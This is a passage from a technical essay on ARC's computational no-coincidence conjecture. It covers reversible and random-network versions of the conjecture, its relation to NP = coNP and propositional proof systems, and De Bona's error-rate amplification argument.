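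The same fact meant that ARC could not reuse the old coincidence unchanged, because a reversible circuit always outputs the all-zeros string on exactly one input. Property P instead sets the last $n$ of the $3n$ input wires to 0, which leaves $2n$ free input bits, and looks only at the last $n$ output wires. The resulting function from $2n$ bits to $n$ bits may or may not ever output all zeros, and its input and output lengths are the same as in ARC's previous attempt.

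It also accounts for the number of wires. On $m$ wires, $2^{m-n}$ inputs end in $n$ zeros, and a random permutation sends each of them to an output ending in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of violating inputs is $2^{m-2n}$. With $2n$ wires this would be 1, and P would hold about 37% of the time. Adding another $n$ wires raises the expected number to $2^n$, which makes P an outrageous coincidence. Each trial input still has only a $2^{-n}$ chance of violating P, so testing a handful of inputs is as useless here as it was for circuits with many output bits.

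Reversibility alone does not make a circuit behave like a random permutation. After $d$ layers of three-bit gates, an output bit depends on at most $3^d$ input bits, so a shallow circuit mixes its input poorly. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* proves that deeper circuits mix well in a limited sense, when random three-bit gates are arranged in a fixed two-dimensional grid and each acts on neighbouring wires. On $N$ wires, a depth of about $\sqrt{N} \times k^3$, up to logarithmic factors, makes the outputs on any $k$ inputs look nearly like those of a random permutation. ARC assigns wires to gates at random, so the theorem does not directly apply to its distribution.

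As far as ARC knows, reversible circuits avoid the defects of its earlier attempts. If someone found a verifier that worked by sampling inputs, ARC would want to revise the conjecture rather than count it as proved.

### The choice of gates

As the commenter's objection about Toffoli gates showed, a reversible version can still be trivial. A circuit of Toffoli gates alone leaves the all-zeros string and every string with a single 1 unchanged, so it has at least $2n + 1$ violating inputs. Adding CNOT gates does not fix this, because they also leave the all-zeros string unchanged, but adding NOT gates does.

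Circuits made only of NOT and CNOT gates are trivial for another reason. Each output bit is the parity of some set of input bits, possibly flipped, so finding a violating input means solving $n$ linear equations modulo 2 in the $2n$ free bits. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, determines in polynomial time whether a solution exists. $V$ can thus decide P exactly for every such circuit without advice. Yet deep random circuits of this kind scramble any two inputs as thoroughly as a random permutation would, so good mixing of pairs does not ensure that the conjecture is nontrivial.

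ARC avoids both cases by drawing gates from all 40,320 three-bit bijections. Only 1,344 of these, one in 30, compute parities in this way, so a random circuit with $n^3$ gates contains only such gates with probability $30^{-n^3}$.

### Random neural networks as an alternative

ARC is ultimately interested in neural networks, which reversible circuits do not resemble much. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random networks that could replace random circuits. They wanted networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because this independence makes a coincidence improbable.

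Their networks have $n$ numbers in each layer. Each layer takes random weighted sums of the previous layer's values, and an activation function $\sigma$ then transforms each sum. The weights are Gaussian with mean zero, there are no constant offsets, and the variance of the weights keeps the typical size of the numbers steady from layer to layer. For any fixed set of inputs in which none is a multiple of another, Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation between outputs on different inputs shrinks exponentially with depth exactly when $\sigma$ is nonlinear and

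$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}[\sigma(z)] = 0,$$

so that $\sigma$ averages to zero on a standard normal input. If the average is not zero, the correlation tends to a positive limit.

The proof tracks the correlation $k$ between a network's values on two inputs. It writes $\sigma$ as a sum $\sum_j a_j \mathrm{He}_j$ of Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to Gaussian averages, in which $a_0$ is the mean of $\sigma$. One layer then changes the correlation from $k$ to

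$$\mathcal{C}(k) = \frac{\sum_j a_j^2\, j!\, k^j}{\sum_j a_j^2\, j!}.$$

If $a_0$ is not zero, then $\mathcal{C}(0)$ is positive, and a layer creates correlation between inputs that had none. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. Two uncorrelated inputs to a ReLU network reach a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation eventually approaches 1. Consistent with this, Mozeika and colleagues found that very deep random ReLU networks compute only constant Boolean functions. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU gives it mean zero, and each layer then multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73. The S-shaped function tanh already has mean zero.

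The independence is weaker than for reversible circuits. The derivation ignores effects of order $1/n^2$, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with the depth. At a depth proportional to $\log n$, the dependence is therefore only polynomially small in $n$, whereas Dunbar and Aaronson attribute exponentially small dependence to random reversible circuits. The theorem also concerns a fixed set of inputs, while a no-coincidence conjecture involves exponentially many inputs in $n$.

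Dunbar and Aaronson nevertheless state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and depth proportional to $\log n$. The coincidence is that none of the $2^n$ inputs of 1s and −1s produces an output whose entries are all negative. They take no position on whether this version is true.

As stated, though, the coincidence does not seem to be rare. The random weights in the last layer make each output entry negative with probability one half, independently of the other entries, so a given input produces an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$. With $2^n$ inputs, the expected number of all-negative outputs is exactly 1. A tanh network without offsets also satisfies $C(-x) = -C(x)$, so its inputs come in pairs with opposite outputs, a case that the theorem excludes. If the outputs are otherwise independent, the chance that none is all negative is about

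$$(1 - 2^{1-n})^{2^{n-1}} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%.$$

A verifier that must accept 37% of networks cannot reject 99% of them. Even if it had to reject only 99% of the networks without the property, a property that holds for over a third of networks needs no special explanation. A reversible version with $2n$ wires would have had the same problem, and extra inputs fix it here too. If the property were that the first $n/2$ output entries are never all negative, the expected number of exceptions would be $2^{n/2}$, and under the same independence assumption the chance of having none would fall to about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$.

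## Why would the version without exceptions imply NP = coNP?

ARC describes its conjecture as a much weaker version of NP = coNP and claims that changing the 99% to 100% would make the two equivalent. This can be right only if the 100% applies just to the random circuits that lack property P, since $V$ must accept the circuits that have it.

The equivalence depends on how hard it is to decide P. ARC says the problem is coNP-hard, and De Bona adds in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that it is also in coNP, which makes it coNP-complete. It is in coNP because a violating input is a short disproof that anyone can check by running the circuit once.

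A polynomial-time algorithm that converts any Boolean circuit $B$ with one output bit into a reversible circuit that has P exactly when $B$ outputs 0 on every input would prove that deciding P is coNP-hard. This is because deciding whether $B$ outputs 0 on every input is coNP-complete.

### ARC's reduction

In a footnote, ARC takes a circuit $B$ with $n$ input bits and divides $3n$ wires into three blocks $x$, $y$ and $z$ of $n$ wires each. It then defines

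$$C(x,y,z) = \begin{cases}(x,y,z) & \text{if } B(x)=1\\ (x,y,\bar z) & \text{if } B(x)=0,\end{cases}$$

where $\bar z$ is $z$ with every bit flipped. Since $x$ passes through unchanged, applying $C$ twice restores the original input, so $C$ is a permutation.

Only inputs with $z = 0\ldots0$ matter for P. If $B(x) = 1$, $C$ leaves such an input unchanged, which violates P. If $B(x) = 0$, $C$ outputs ones in the last $n$ bits, so there is no violation. So $C$ has P exactly when $B$ is unsatisfiable.

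The footnote says instead that $C$ has P exactly when $B$ is satisfiable. This must be a slip, because such a reduction would turn Circuit-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a problem in coNP and so prove that NP = coNP. With "satisfiable" corrected to "unsatisfiable", the reduction establishes the coNP-hardness that ARC claims.

The footnote also doesn't show how to build the circuit. It defines a permutation, but $V$ takes a circuit as input, so the translation has to output a network of reversible gates. Computing $B(x)$ requires scratch wires for the intermediate values, and all $3n$ wires already carry data. However, P concerns only inputs on which the last $n$ wires start at 0, and on those inputs these wires can serve as clean scratch space.

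### Building the circuit from three-bit gates

Suppose $B$ has $m$ input bits and $s$ gates, each with one or two inputs. Choose any $n$ that is at least $m$ and at least $s+1$. The first $2n$ wires carry the $m$ bits of $x$ and $2n-m$ bits that the circuit never uses. Among the last $n$ wires, each gate of $B$ gets a scratch wire of its own, and one further wire serves as a flag. The circuit works in three steps:

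1. **Compute.** For each gate $g$ of $B$, in order, apply the reversible gate $(a,b,c) \mapsto (a,b,c\oplus g(a,b))$. Here $a$ and $b$ are the wires that hold the inputs of $g$, $c$ is its scratch wire, and $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2. If $c$ starts at 0, it ends up holding $g(a,b)$. When $g$ is AND, this is the Toffoli gate.
2. **Set the flag.** Flip the flag wire if the wire holding the output of $B$ is 0.
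3. **Uncompute.** Apply the gates of step 1 again in reverse order. Each of them undoes itself, so the scratch wires return to 0 while the flag keeps its value.

On an input ending in $n$ zeros, the last $n$ wires therefore end at 0, except that the flag ends at 1 when $B(x) = 0$. The violating inputs are exactly those with $B(x) = 1$, so the circuit has P exactly when $B$ is unsatisfiable. Without Step 3, leftover intermediate values could keep the output from ending in $n$ zeros, and the circuit could have P even though $B$ is satisfiable. If some of the last $n$ wires start at 1, the scratch wires may hold meaningless values, but P doesn't depend on those inputs.

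The circuit must also have ARC's shape, since $V$ can treat circuits of any other shape separately. The three steps use $2s+1$ gates, and $n^2 \ge (s+1)^2 \ge 2s+1$, so there are enough layers for each gate to have its own. Each gate acts on a group of three wires that includes all the wires it needs. Identity gates, which change nothing, act on the other groups in that layer and on every group in the unused layers. The identity is one of the 40,320 three-bit bijections, so ARC's distribution can produce the resulting circuit.

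The techniques are well known. *Two combinatorial MA-complete problems* (2020) describes it as folklore that making a circuit reversible requires a number of extra gates at most proportional to its size. In *Computational Complexity of Enumerative 3-Manifold Invariants*, Samperton (2018) proved that a problem very close to this one is hard. His problem requires half of the input wires and half of the output wires to be 0, while P fixes a third of each. The circuit in his proof also computes, sets a negated flag and uncomputes. He called the theorem standard but included a proof because he had not found one in the literature. Kuperberg and Samperton (2017) had used the same theorem in *Computational complexity and 3-manifolds and zombies* to show that counting certain algebraic structures attached to three-dimensional spaces is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula.

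### An example with two variables

The formula "$x$ and $y$ are both 1, and they differ" is unsatisfiable. As a circuit it has three gates, $a = x \wedge y$, $b = x \oplus y$ and $c = a \wedge b$. The three gate outputs and the flag need four scratch wires, so we set $n = 4$. The reversible circuit then has 12 wires, 16 layers and 64 gates. Seven of the gates carry out the computation, and the other 57 are identities.

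Only $x$ and $y$ affect what happens on the last four wires, so four cases cover all $2^8 = 256$ inputs that end in four zeros:

| $x$ | $y$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Flag | Last four wires at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0001 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0001 |

No output ends in four zeros, so the circuit satisfies P. Suppose we change "they differ" to "they agree", which negates $b$. The assignment $x = y = 1$ satisfies the new formula, so $c$ is 1, the flag stays at 0, and the output ends in 0000. The six unused wires can hold any values, so the new circuit has $2^6 = 64$ inputs that violate P.

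### The implications in both directions

Suppose the exact version is true. Then some $V$ accepts an advice string for every circuit of ARC's shape that has P, and accepts none for any circuit of that shape that lacks P. We can therefore prove that a Boolean circuit $B$ always outputs 0 by translating it into a reversible circuit and supplying the advice string for that circuit. The translation takes polynomial time and the advice is short, so the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit always outputs 0, which is coNP-complete, is in NP. Every problem in coNP is then in NP. By taking complements, every problem in NP is also in coNP, so NP = coNP.

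Conversely, suppose NP = coNP. P is in coNP, so it is also in NP and therefore has a polynomial-time verifier with no false acceptances. This verifier satisfies the exact version and therefore ARC's conjecture. If the 99% refers to all random circuits rather than those without P, the argument also requires that at most 1% of random circuits have P.

A disproof of the conjecture would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ. It would also prove that P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time) differs from NP. If P equaled NP, then NP would equal coNP, because reversing the answers of a polynomial-time algorithm solves the complementary problem in the same time. De Bona concludes that the conjecture should be rather hard to disprove.

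The conjecture itself is not known to imply NP = coNP. The argument for the exact version fails once $V$ may make mistakes, because $V$ could be wrong about all the circuits that the translation produces. At most $2n-1$ of the $n^3$ gates in these circuits do anything, whereas only about one gate in 40,320 is an identity in a random circuit. For $n \ge 2$, $V$ could therefore accept every circuit in which more than half the gates are identities. At $n = 4$, a random circuit meets this condition with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-134}$, so accepting such circuits uses almost none of the 1% allowance. But $V$ would then accept the translation of every formula, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. ARC described a similar shortcut in the discussion of its post, in which $V$ first compares the proportions of the different gate types with those in a random circuit and accepts the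 circuit if they differ too much.

ARC's researchers believe that the conjecture is true and that NP and coNP differ. When De Bona posted a question about how far below 1% the error rate can go, one of them commented that it was pretty unlikely anyone could easily show the conjecture to be equivalent to NP = coNP.

### Zero violating inputs or very many

A circuit lacks P if even one of its $2^{2n}$ relevant inputs is violating, whereas a random circuit has about $2^n$ violating inputs. One might therefore suspect that P is hard to decide only because of circuits with very few violating inputs, and that $V$ would need no exceptions other than those circuits.

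The translation rules this out. A violating input of the translated circuit consists of a satisfying assignment for $B$ and arbitrary values on the $2n-m$ unused wires. If $B$ has $k$ satisfying assignments, the number of violating inputs is

$$k \times 2^{2n-m}.$$

Because $m \le n$, this count is either zero or at least $2^n$. It is 64 for the satisfiable example above, compared with about 16 for a random circuit with $n = 4$.

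A verifier that accepted every circuit with P and rejected every circuit with at least $2^n$ violating inputs, but could either accept or reject the rest, would still imply NP = coNP, because the translation never produces any of the remaining circuits. It is therefore coNP-hard to distinguish circuits with no violating inputs from circuits with as many as a typical random circuit has.

Adding unused wires widens the gap. For example, if a Boolean circuit with 100 inputs and 5,000 gates is satisfiable, its translation with $n = 10{,}000$ has at least $2^{19{,}900}$ violating inputs, while a random circuit of that size has about $2^{10{,}000}$. More generally, $n$ can be any fixed power of $m$ (or larger, if $B$ has more gates than that). So for any fixed $\delta > 0$, it is coNP-hard to distinguish circuits with P from circuits in which a fraction $2^{-n^{\delta}}$ of the relevant inputs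 violate P. In a random circuit, the fraction is only about $2^{-n}$.

If one relevant input in a thousand is a violating input, 5,000 random trials will miss them all with a probability of only 0.7%. Random sampling works efficiently whenever the fraction of violating inputs is at least one over a polynomial in $n$.

### Short proofs for every tautology

A formula is a tautology if it is true under every assignment to its variables, or equivalently, if its negation is unsatisfiable. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, asked whether some proof system gives every tautology a short proof. Such a system exists exactly when NP equals coNP.

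They defined a proof system as any polynomial-time function that maps strings to tautologies and reaches every tautology. A string that the function maps to a given tautology counts as a proof of it. *The Complexity of Propositional Proofs* (Segerlind, 2007) states the definition in a form that closely resembles ARC's. In this form, a polynomial-time $V$ reads a formula and a string, accepts some string for every tautology, and accepts no string for any other formula. The definition is broad enough that a proof can be a derivation from axioms, a record of a satisfiability algorithm's complete run on the negated formula, or a formal proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, that the formula is a tautology.

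A proof system is polynomially bounded if every tautology has a proof whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the formula's length. Cook and Reckhow proved that such a system exists if and only if NP = coNP. The proof is very similar to the one for the exact version of the conjecture. A polynomially bounded system puts the tautologies, which form a coNP-complete set, into NP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then tautologies have an NP verifier, which is a polynomially bounded proof system.

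If NP = coNP, a single fixed proof language has a short proof for every tautology, though finding the proof might still be very hard. There would also be consequences outside propositional logic. Cook and Reckhow point out that whether a statement of set theory has a formal proof of length at most $n$ is a question in NP, because a proof is easy to check. If NP = coNP, then whenever no such proof existed, a certificate of length polynomial in $n$ would rule out all the exponentially many candidates.

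Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system is polynomially bounded. Textbook systems with a finite list of axiom schemes and rules, such as "from A and 'A implies B', infer B", are called Frege systems. A proof in one Frege system can be translated into any other with at most polynomial growth, so either all of them are polynomially bounded or none is. In 2007, Segerlind described whether they are polynomially bounded as the fundamental open problem of the field, which had resisted decades of effort. Researchers had settled weaker cases. For instance, Miklós Ajtai showed that the pigeonhole formulas have no polynomial-size Frege proofs if there is a fixed limit on how often the formulas in the proof alternate between "and" and "or".

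Results of this kind count against NP = coNP only indirectly. For example, the pigeonhole formulas, which have no short resolution proofs, do have short proofs in extended Frege systems, where a proof can introduce abbreviations for long formulas. A proof that NP and coNP differ would have to show that no proof system has short proofs of all tautologies.

ARC's $V$ may accept some circuits that lack P, so it is not a proof system. A verifier that accepted only ZFC proofs of P would meet the average-case requirement, assuming ZFC never proves that a circuit has P when it doesn't. It would meet the worst-case requirement only if every circuit with P had a ZFC proof of polynomial length, which would again imply NP = coNP.

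The 1% allowance also differs from letting a verifier toss coins. A randomised verifier has at most a small chance of error on every statement, even the most contrived. ARC's $V$ tosses no coins, and it may be wrong every time about certain circuits as long as those circuits are rare. Problems whose yes-answers have short proofs for a randomised verifier form the class MA, and Segerlind notes that MA equals NP under plausible conjectures.

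### Comparison with circuit equivalence

Other properties of reversible circuits besides P are also hard to decide. In *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, Jordan (2013) studied whether two circuits are equivalent, and distinguished two senses of equivalence. Weakly equivalent circuits agree when the scratch wires start at 0 and their final values are ignored. Strongly equivalent circuits compute the same permutation on all inputs.

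Weak equivalence is easy to prove coNP-complete, because reversible circuits can carry out any Boolean computation when they have clean scratch wires. P resembles weak equivalence in that its last $n$ wires start at 0, but it also depends on the final values of those wires, so the translation has to uncompute. Strong equivalence is more difficult to handle because it covers every starting value, so no wire is guaranteed to be clean.

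Jordan solved this with a theorem of David Barrington, which shows how to turn a formula of depth $d$ into a list of at most $4^d$ instructions. Each instruction reads one variable and applies one of two permutations to five objects, depending on the variable's value. Together, the instructions perform a fixed cyclic permutation $\alpha$ of all five objects if the formula is true, and leave the objects in place if it is false. For formulas in the standard form used for satisfiability, the depth is logarithmic in the length, so the list has polynomial length.

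Jordan's circuit stores the five objects on five wires, which may hold any bits. It swaps the first two wires, runs the instructions, swaps the first two wires again, and runs the instructions backwards. If the formula is false, the two swaps cancel. If it is true, the result is a combination of $(1\,2)$, $\alpha$, $(1\,2)$ and $\alpha^{-1}$, which does not cancel. The circuit therefore leaves every input unchanged exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The instructions also require one wire that holds a 1. Jordan makes this wire control both swaps, so if it holds a 0, neither swap happens and the instructions cancel against their own reversal.

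The proof uses only Fredkin gates, which swap two bits if a third is 1. Three Toffoli gates can replace one Fredkin gate, so the result holds for Toffoli circuits too. *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020) gives another proof that strong equivalence is coNP-complete.

A finite set of local rules, each replacing a few neighbouring gates with others that have the same effect, can turn any Toffoli circuit into any strongly equivalent one. Jordan concludes that if NP and coNP differ, some such pairs need more than polynomially many applications of the rules. Otherwise, a short list of steps would prove equivalence in every case.

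The same reasoning limits one natural kind of advice for P. The string $\pi$ could list rewriting steps that turn a circuit into one where P is obvious, for example because one of the last $n$ wires passes through a single NOT gate and nothing else. $V$ could check each step. Because $V$ would never accept a circuit without P, some circuits with P must have no short advice of this kind unless NP = coNP.

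## How close to 100% can the 99% be pushed?

Let the error rate $\varepsilon$ be the share of random circuits lacking property P that $V$ may wrongly accept. ARC's conjecture allows an error rate of 1%, while the exact version allows none and is equivalent to NP = coNP. Each $\varepsilon$ between the two gives another conjecture, which is stronger when $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

### What an error rate of 1% allows

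Hilton used random strings to explain the difference between 99% and 100%. In a very long random string, the share of 0s almost certainly lies between 49.9% and 50.1%. For ten million bits, a share outside that range is more than six standard deviations from the mean. Strings outside the range do exist, such as the string of all zeros. An exact test has to handle these exceptions, which a test that may be wrong about 1% of strings can ignore.

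In the same way, $V$ only has to notice some sign that a circuit is non-random in a way that could make P true. Hilton's example is the check on the proportions of gate types. How far the proportions must stray before $V$ may accept depends on $\varepsilon$. For instance, half of the 40,320 three-bit bijections are even permutations, meaning that an even number of swaps produces them. A random circuit with $n = 16$ has 4,096 gates, of which 2,048 are even on average, with a standard deviation of 32. If $V$ spends its whole allowance on this one check, it can accept the following circuits without reading $\pi$:

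| Allowed error at $n = 16$ | Number of wrong acceptances allowed | Circuits $V$ can accept on sight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2^{92{,}693}$ | even gates more than 82 away from 2,048 |
| $2^{-16}$, or 0.0015% | $2^{92{,}684}$ | even gates more than 138 away from 2,048 |
| $2^{-4{,}096}$ | $2^{88{,}604}$ | all 4,096 gates even |
| below $2^{-92{,}700}$ | 0 | none |

$V$ can accept some oddly built circuits on sight, without analyzing them further. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, it can accept fewer this way and must check whether the unusual structure of the others has anything to do with P. Neyman gave this as his basic intuition for why a smaller error rate should require more thorough checks.

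### Neyman's guesses

Neyman called the 99% a "kind-of lazy way" to state a bold conjecture without settling how the error rate depends on $n$, the length of $\pi$ or the running time of $V$. He suspected that two stronger versions are also true. In one, the fraction of circuits $V$ gets wrong is exponentially small in $n$. In the other, the error rate can be any $\varepsilon > 0$, but the length of $\pi$ or the running time of $V$ depends on $1/\varepsilon$, perhaps exponentially.

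The version with exponentially small error is much more demanding. At $n = 100$, an error of $2^{-n}$ is about $10^{-30}$, and $V$ must still run in polynomial time. Brute force decides P exactly with $2^{2n}$ runs of the circuit, so a verifier whose running time contains a factor of $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ saves time only while $\varepsilon$ is above roughly $1/(2n)$, which is 0.5% at $n = 100$. Such a verifier could run in polynomial time only if $\varepsilon$ fell no faster than $1/\log n$ as $n$ grows.

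Neyman offered no proof of either version. The mistakes ARC considers inevitable, on circuits that leave some wires untouched, are far rarer than $2^{-n}$, which gives some support to the version with exponentially small error.

### Where the tolerance runs out

All circuits of ARC's shape are equally likely. At $n = 16$, it takes about 92,700 bits to specify one, so each has a probability of about $2^{-92{,}700}$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than this, a single false acceptance would push the error rate above $\varepsilon$, so $V$ has to be exact. For larger $n$, each circuit has a probability of about $2^{-n^3(2\log_2 n + 14.6)}$. A conjecture that requires an error rate below that is the same as the exact version, which is equivalent to NP = coNP.

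A variant of the translation from Boolean to reversible circuits shows that the tolerance loses most of its value well before this point. Take a Boolean circuit $B$ with $m$ input bits and $s$ gates, where $m \le s$, and let $n$ be much larger than $s$, for example $n = s^2$. The first $s+1$ layers compute $B$ on scratch wires and, if $B$ outputs 0, set a flag on one of the last $n$ wires to 1. The later layers are random, except that they must carry the flag's value unchanged to the end.

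If $B$ is unsatisfiable, the flag always ends at 1, so every circuit built this way has P. If $B$ is satisfiable, at least $2^{2n-m}$ of the relevant inputs leave the flag at 0. About one in $2^{n-1}$ of those should also end with zeros on the other $n-1$ wires, so nearly all of the circuits lack P. This step assumes that the random layers scramble any two inputs almost independently.

Since only one gate in 35 preserves the flag, circuits built from a given $B$ make up roughly $35^{-n^2}$ of all random circuits for large $n$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is less than half this fraction. Then $V$ has acceptable advice for all of these circuits when $B$ is unsatisfiable, and for at most about half of them when $B$ is satisfiable. A sceptic could build twenty of these circuits at random and ask for advice for each. If $B$ were satisfiable, the probability that all twenty had acceptable advice would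 be at most about one in a million.

Unsatisfiable formulas would thus have short proofs that a randomized verifier could check, which most complexity theorists find about as hard to believe as NP = coNP. Neyman's exponentially small error is still far above this level. At $n = 100$, $2^{-n}$ is $2^{-100}$, while $35^{-n^2}$ is about $2^{-51{,}000}$.

### De Bona's amplification

$V$ is deterministic, so running it again on the same circuit does not reduce the error. It has to be run on a second circuit whose status depends on that of the original. The inverse circuit is an easy choice, since it has P exactly when $C$ does. A verifier that takes advice for both circuits and accepts only if $V$ accepts both still accepts every circuit with P, and it is wrong about $C$ only when $V$ is wrong about both. But if $V$ is wrong about circuits with too many even gates, checking the inverse does not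 help, because the inverse of an even gate is even and the inverse circuit also has too many.

In March 2025, De Bona published a more elaborate method in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. Let $V$ be a verifier that satisfies ARC's conjecture, and let $F$ be the set of its false acceptances. The method builds the second circuit from $F$.

1. $F$ is in NP. A violating input proves that a circuit lacks P, and an advice string proves that $V$ accepts it, so the two together prove that the circuit belongs to $F$.
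2. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete. Some polynomial-time translation $f$ therefore turns each circuit $C$ into a circuit $f(C)$ that lacks P exactly when $C$ is in $F$.
3. A new verifier $V_1$ reads two advice strings. It accepts $C$ if $V$ accepts $C$ with one of them and $f(C)$ with the other.

Three cases cover every circuit:

| Circuit $C$ | Can $V$ accept $C$? | $f(C)$ | Can $V$ accept $f(C)$? | Can $V_1$ accept $C$? |
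|---|---|---|---|---|
| has P | yes | has P | yes | yes |
| lacks P, outside $F$ | no | has P | yes | no |
| lacks P, in $F$ | yes | lacks P | only if $f(C)$ is in $F$ | only if $f(C)$ is in $F$ |

So $V_1$ accepts every circuit with P, as required. Its false acceptances are the members of $F$ that $f$ maps back into $F$. There can't be more of them than before, but without a further assumption there may be just as many.

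De Bona calls his further assumption Reduction-Regularity. It concerns sets $L$ in NP that contain only circuits lacking P, and at most 1% of all circuits lacking P. For each such $L$, it assumes a polynomial-time translation $f$ such that $f(C)$ lacks P exactly when $C$ is in $L$, and $f$ sends at least a fraction $\delta$ of $L$ to circuits outside $L$, where $\delta$ is positive and the same for every $L$.

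With $L = F$, the assumption gives $V_1$ an error rate of at most $0.01(1-\delta)$. The false acceptances of $V_1$ again form a set in NP, so the assumption supplies another translation, $f_1$, and a verifier $V_2$ that runs $V_1$ on both $C$ and $f_1(C)$. After $m$ rounds the error rate is at most

$$0.01\,(1-\delta)^m.$$

Suppose $\delta = 0.1$ and the target is $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. Then $0.9^m$ must be at most $10^{-4}$, which takes 88 rounds. With $\delta = 0.01$, it takes 917 rounds. If the translated circuits behaved like typical circuits without P, of which $V$ rejects 99%, $\delta$ would be 0.99 and two rounds would be enough.

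The method also strengthens the reading in which the 99% refers to all random circuits. If a share $\alpha$ of them has P, the amplified verifier rejects all advice for at least a share $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$, which can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum of $1-\alpha$.

### Is Reduction-Regularity plausible?

De Bona considers the assumption quite reasonable, but he describes how it could fail. Every circuit in $F$ has some structure that leads $V$ to accept it. A translation might send all of $F$ to circuits with the same kind of structure, even though at least 99% of the circuits without P have no such structure. He replies that $f$ can work in two stages, from $F$ to satisfiability and from satisfiability back to circuits, which would probably remove the structure. He allows that the assumption may depend on the distribution of circuits and suggests that experiments might support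 it.

The two-stage route may remove the original circuit's structure, but its second stage adds structure of its own. For example, the translation from Boolean circuits to ARC's shape produces circuits made mostly of identity gates. If $f$ uses this translation, a verifier that accepts all such circuits accepts $f(C)$ for every $C$. Then $f$ maps every circuit in $F$ back into $F$, and no number of rounds lowers the error.

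Another translation could fill the spare layers with random gates that later cancel. But $V$ must accept $f(C)$ whenever $C$ is outside $F$, because $f(C)$ then has P. When $C$ is in $F$, $f(C)$ lacks P, and $V$ must reject it in at least a fraction $\delta$ of cases. Since $f$ builds both kinds of circuit by the same procedure, $V$ cannot use the marks $f$ leaves to tell them apart. It must therefore be correct about P on a fixed share of circuits from a source that ARC's average-case requirement does not cover.

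De Bona's assumption is easier to satisfy because it lets $f$ depend on $L$, so each translation can exploit the weaknesses of a verifier that is already fixed. He also points out that some rounds can fail, as long as infinitely many cut the error by the factor $1-\delta$, though his bounds on the running time no longer apply in that case.

### The cost of each round

If $f$ runs in time $|C|^\gamma$, where $|C|$ is the size of the circuit, then $f(C)$ can have size $|C|^\gamma$. Running $V$ on $f(C)$ multiplies the exponent of the running time by $\gamma$. If every translation has the same $\gamma$, $m$ rounds multiply the exponent by $\gamma^m$, and the bound on the advice length grows the same way. With $\gamma = 2$, the 88 rounds in the example multiply the exponent by $2^{88}$, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$.

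The resulting verifier still counts as polynomial-time because 88 does not depend on $n$. The amplified conjecture is therefore legitimate for each fixed $\varepsilon$, although nobody could run such a verifier. Linear-time translations, with $\gamma = 1$, would not change the exponent. Even then, $V_1$ runs $V$ twice, $V_2$ runs $V_1$ twice, and so on, so 88 rounds can require $2^{88}$ runs of $V$.

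De Bona summarises the running time as exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. More precisely, $\gamma^m$ is proportional to a power of $1/\varepsilon$, and this power appears in the exponent of the running time. For $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 2$, it is about $(1/\varepsilon)^{6.6}$, so an error rate ten times smaller makes the exponent of the running time almost four million times larger.

He acknowledges that a single $\gamma$ for all rounds may be a strong assumption. The standard way to translate an NP problem into satisfiability is to write a formula that describes the verifier's run step by step, and this formula is at least as long as the run. If $V$ takes $|C|^2$ steps, the first translated circuit has size at least $|C|^2$, and $V_1$ needs about $|C|^4$ steps to check it. The next translation describes a run of $V_1$, which brings $V_2$ to $|C|^{16}$. The exponent squares with each further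 round, so two rounds later it is 65,536.

### Why cheap amplification would prove too much

If the number of rounds were unlimited, the rate of false acceptances would fall to zero, and deciding property P would be in NP. De Bona notes that this would imply NP = coNP, but the argument fails because the verifier's running time grows with the number of rounds and need not remain polynomial in the limit. He thinks the amplified version should lower confidence in the original conjecture, but is unsure by how much.

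Hilton disagreed on that point. He found the amplified version plausible with resource requirements that grow exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, so even a proof that needed no extra assumption would not have made him much less confident in the conjecture. He did not see why Reduction-Regularity should be true, but said he might need to think about it more.

In reply, De Bona described a stronger assumption from an earlier version of his post, that each translation sends at least a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining false acceptances to circuits that the original $V$ rejects. Each round then adds one run of $V$, on one more translated circuit, so 88 rounds take 89 runs instead of $2^{88}$. If every translation also keeps to the same $\gamma$, the running time grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

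Neyman saw that this would make amplification too easy. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a verifier whose running time grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ could push its error rate below the probability of drawing any single circuit, and would then never make a mistake. At $n = 16$ and $\delta = 0.1$ this would take about 610,000 rounds. For general $n$ the number of rounds is proportional to the number of bits in the circuit's description, which is polynomial. ARC's conjecture would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP. Neyman did not expect such an equivalence to be easy to prove, which is a reason to doubt the assumptions behind it.

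De Bona conceded that a fixed $\gamma$ was "quite optimistic". He wrote that if the running time of the translations is doubly exponential in the number of rounds, the bound for $V$ is again exponential in $1/\varepsilon$, even under the stronger assumption. The standard translation leads to such growth. If $V$ takes $|C|^2$ steps and each translation describes a run of the latest verifier, the exponent doubles every round and reaches $2^{m+1}$ after $m$ rounds.

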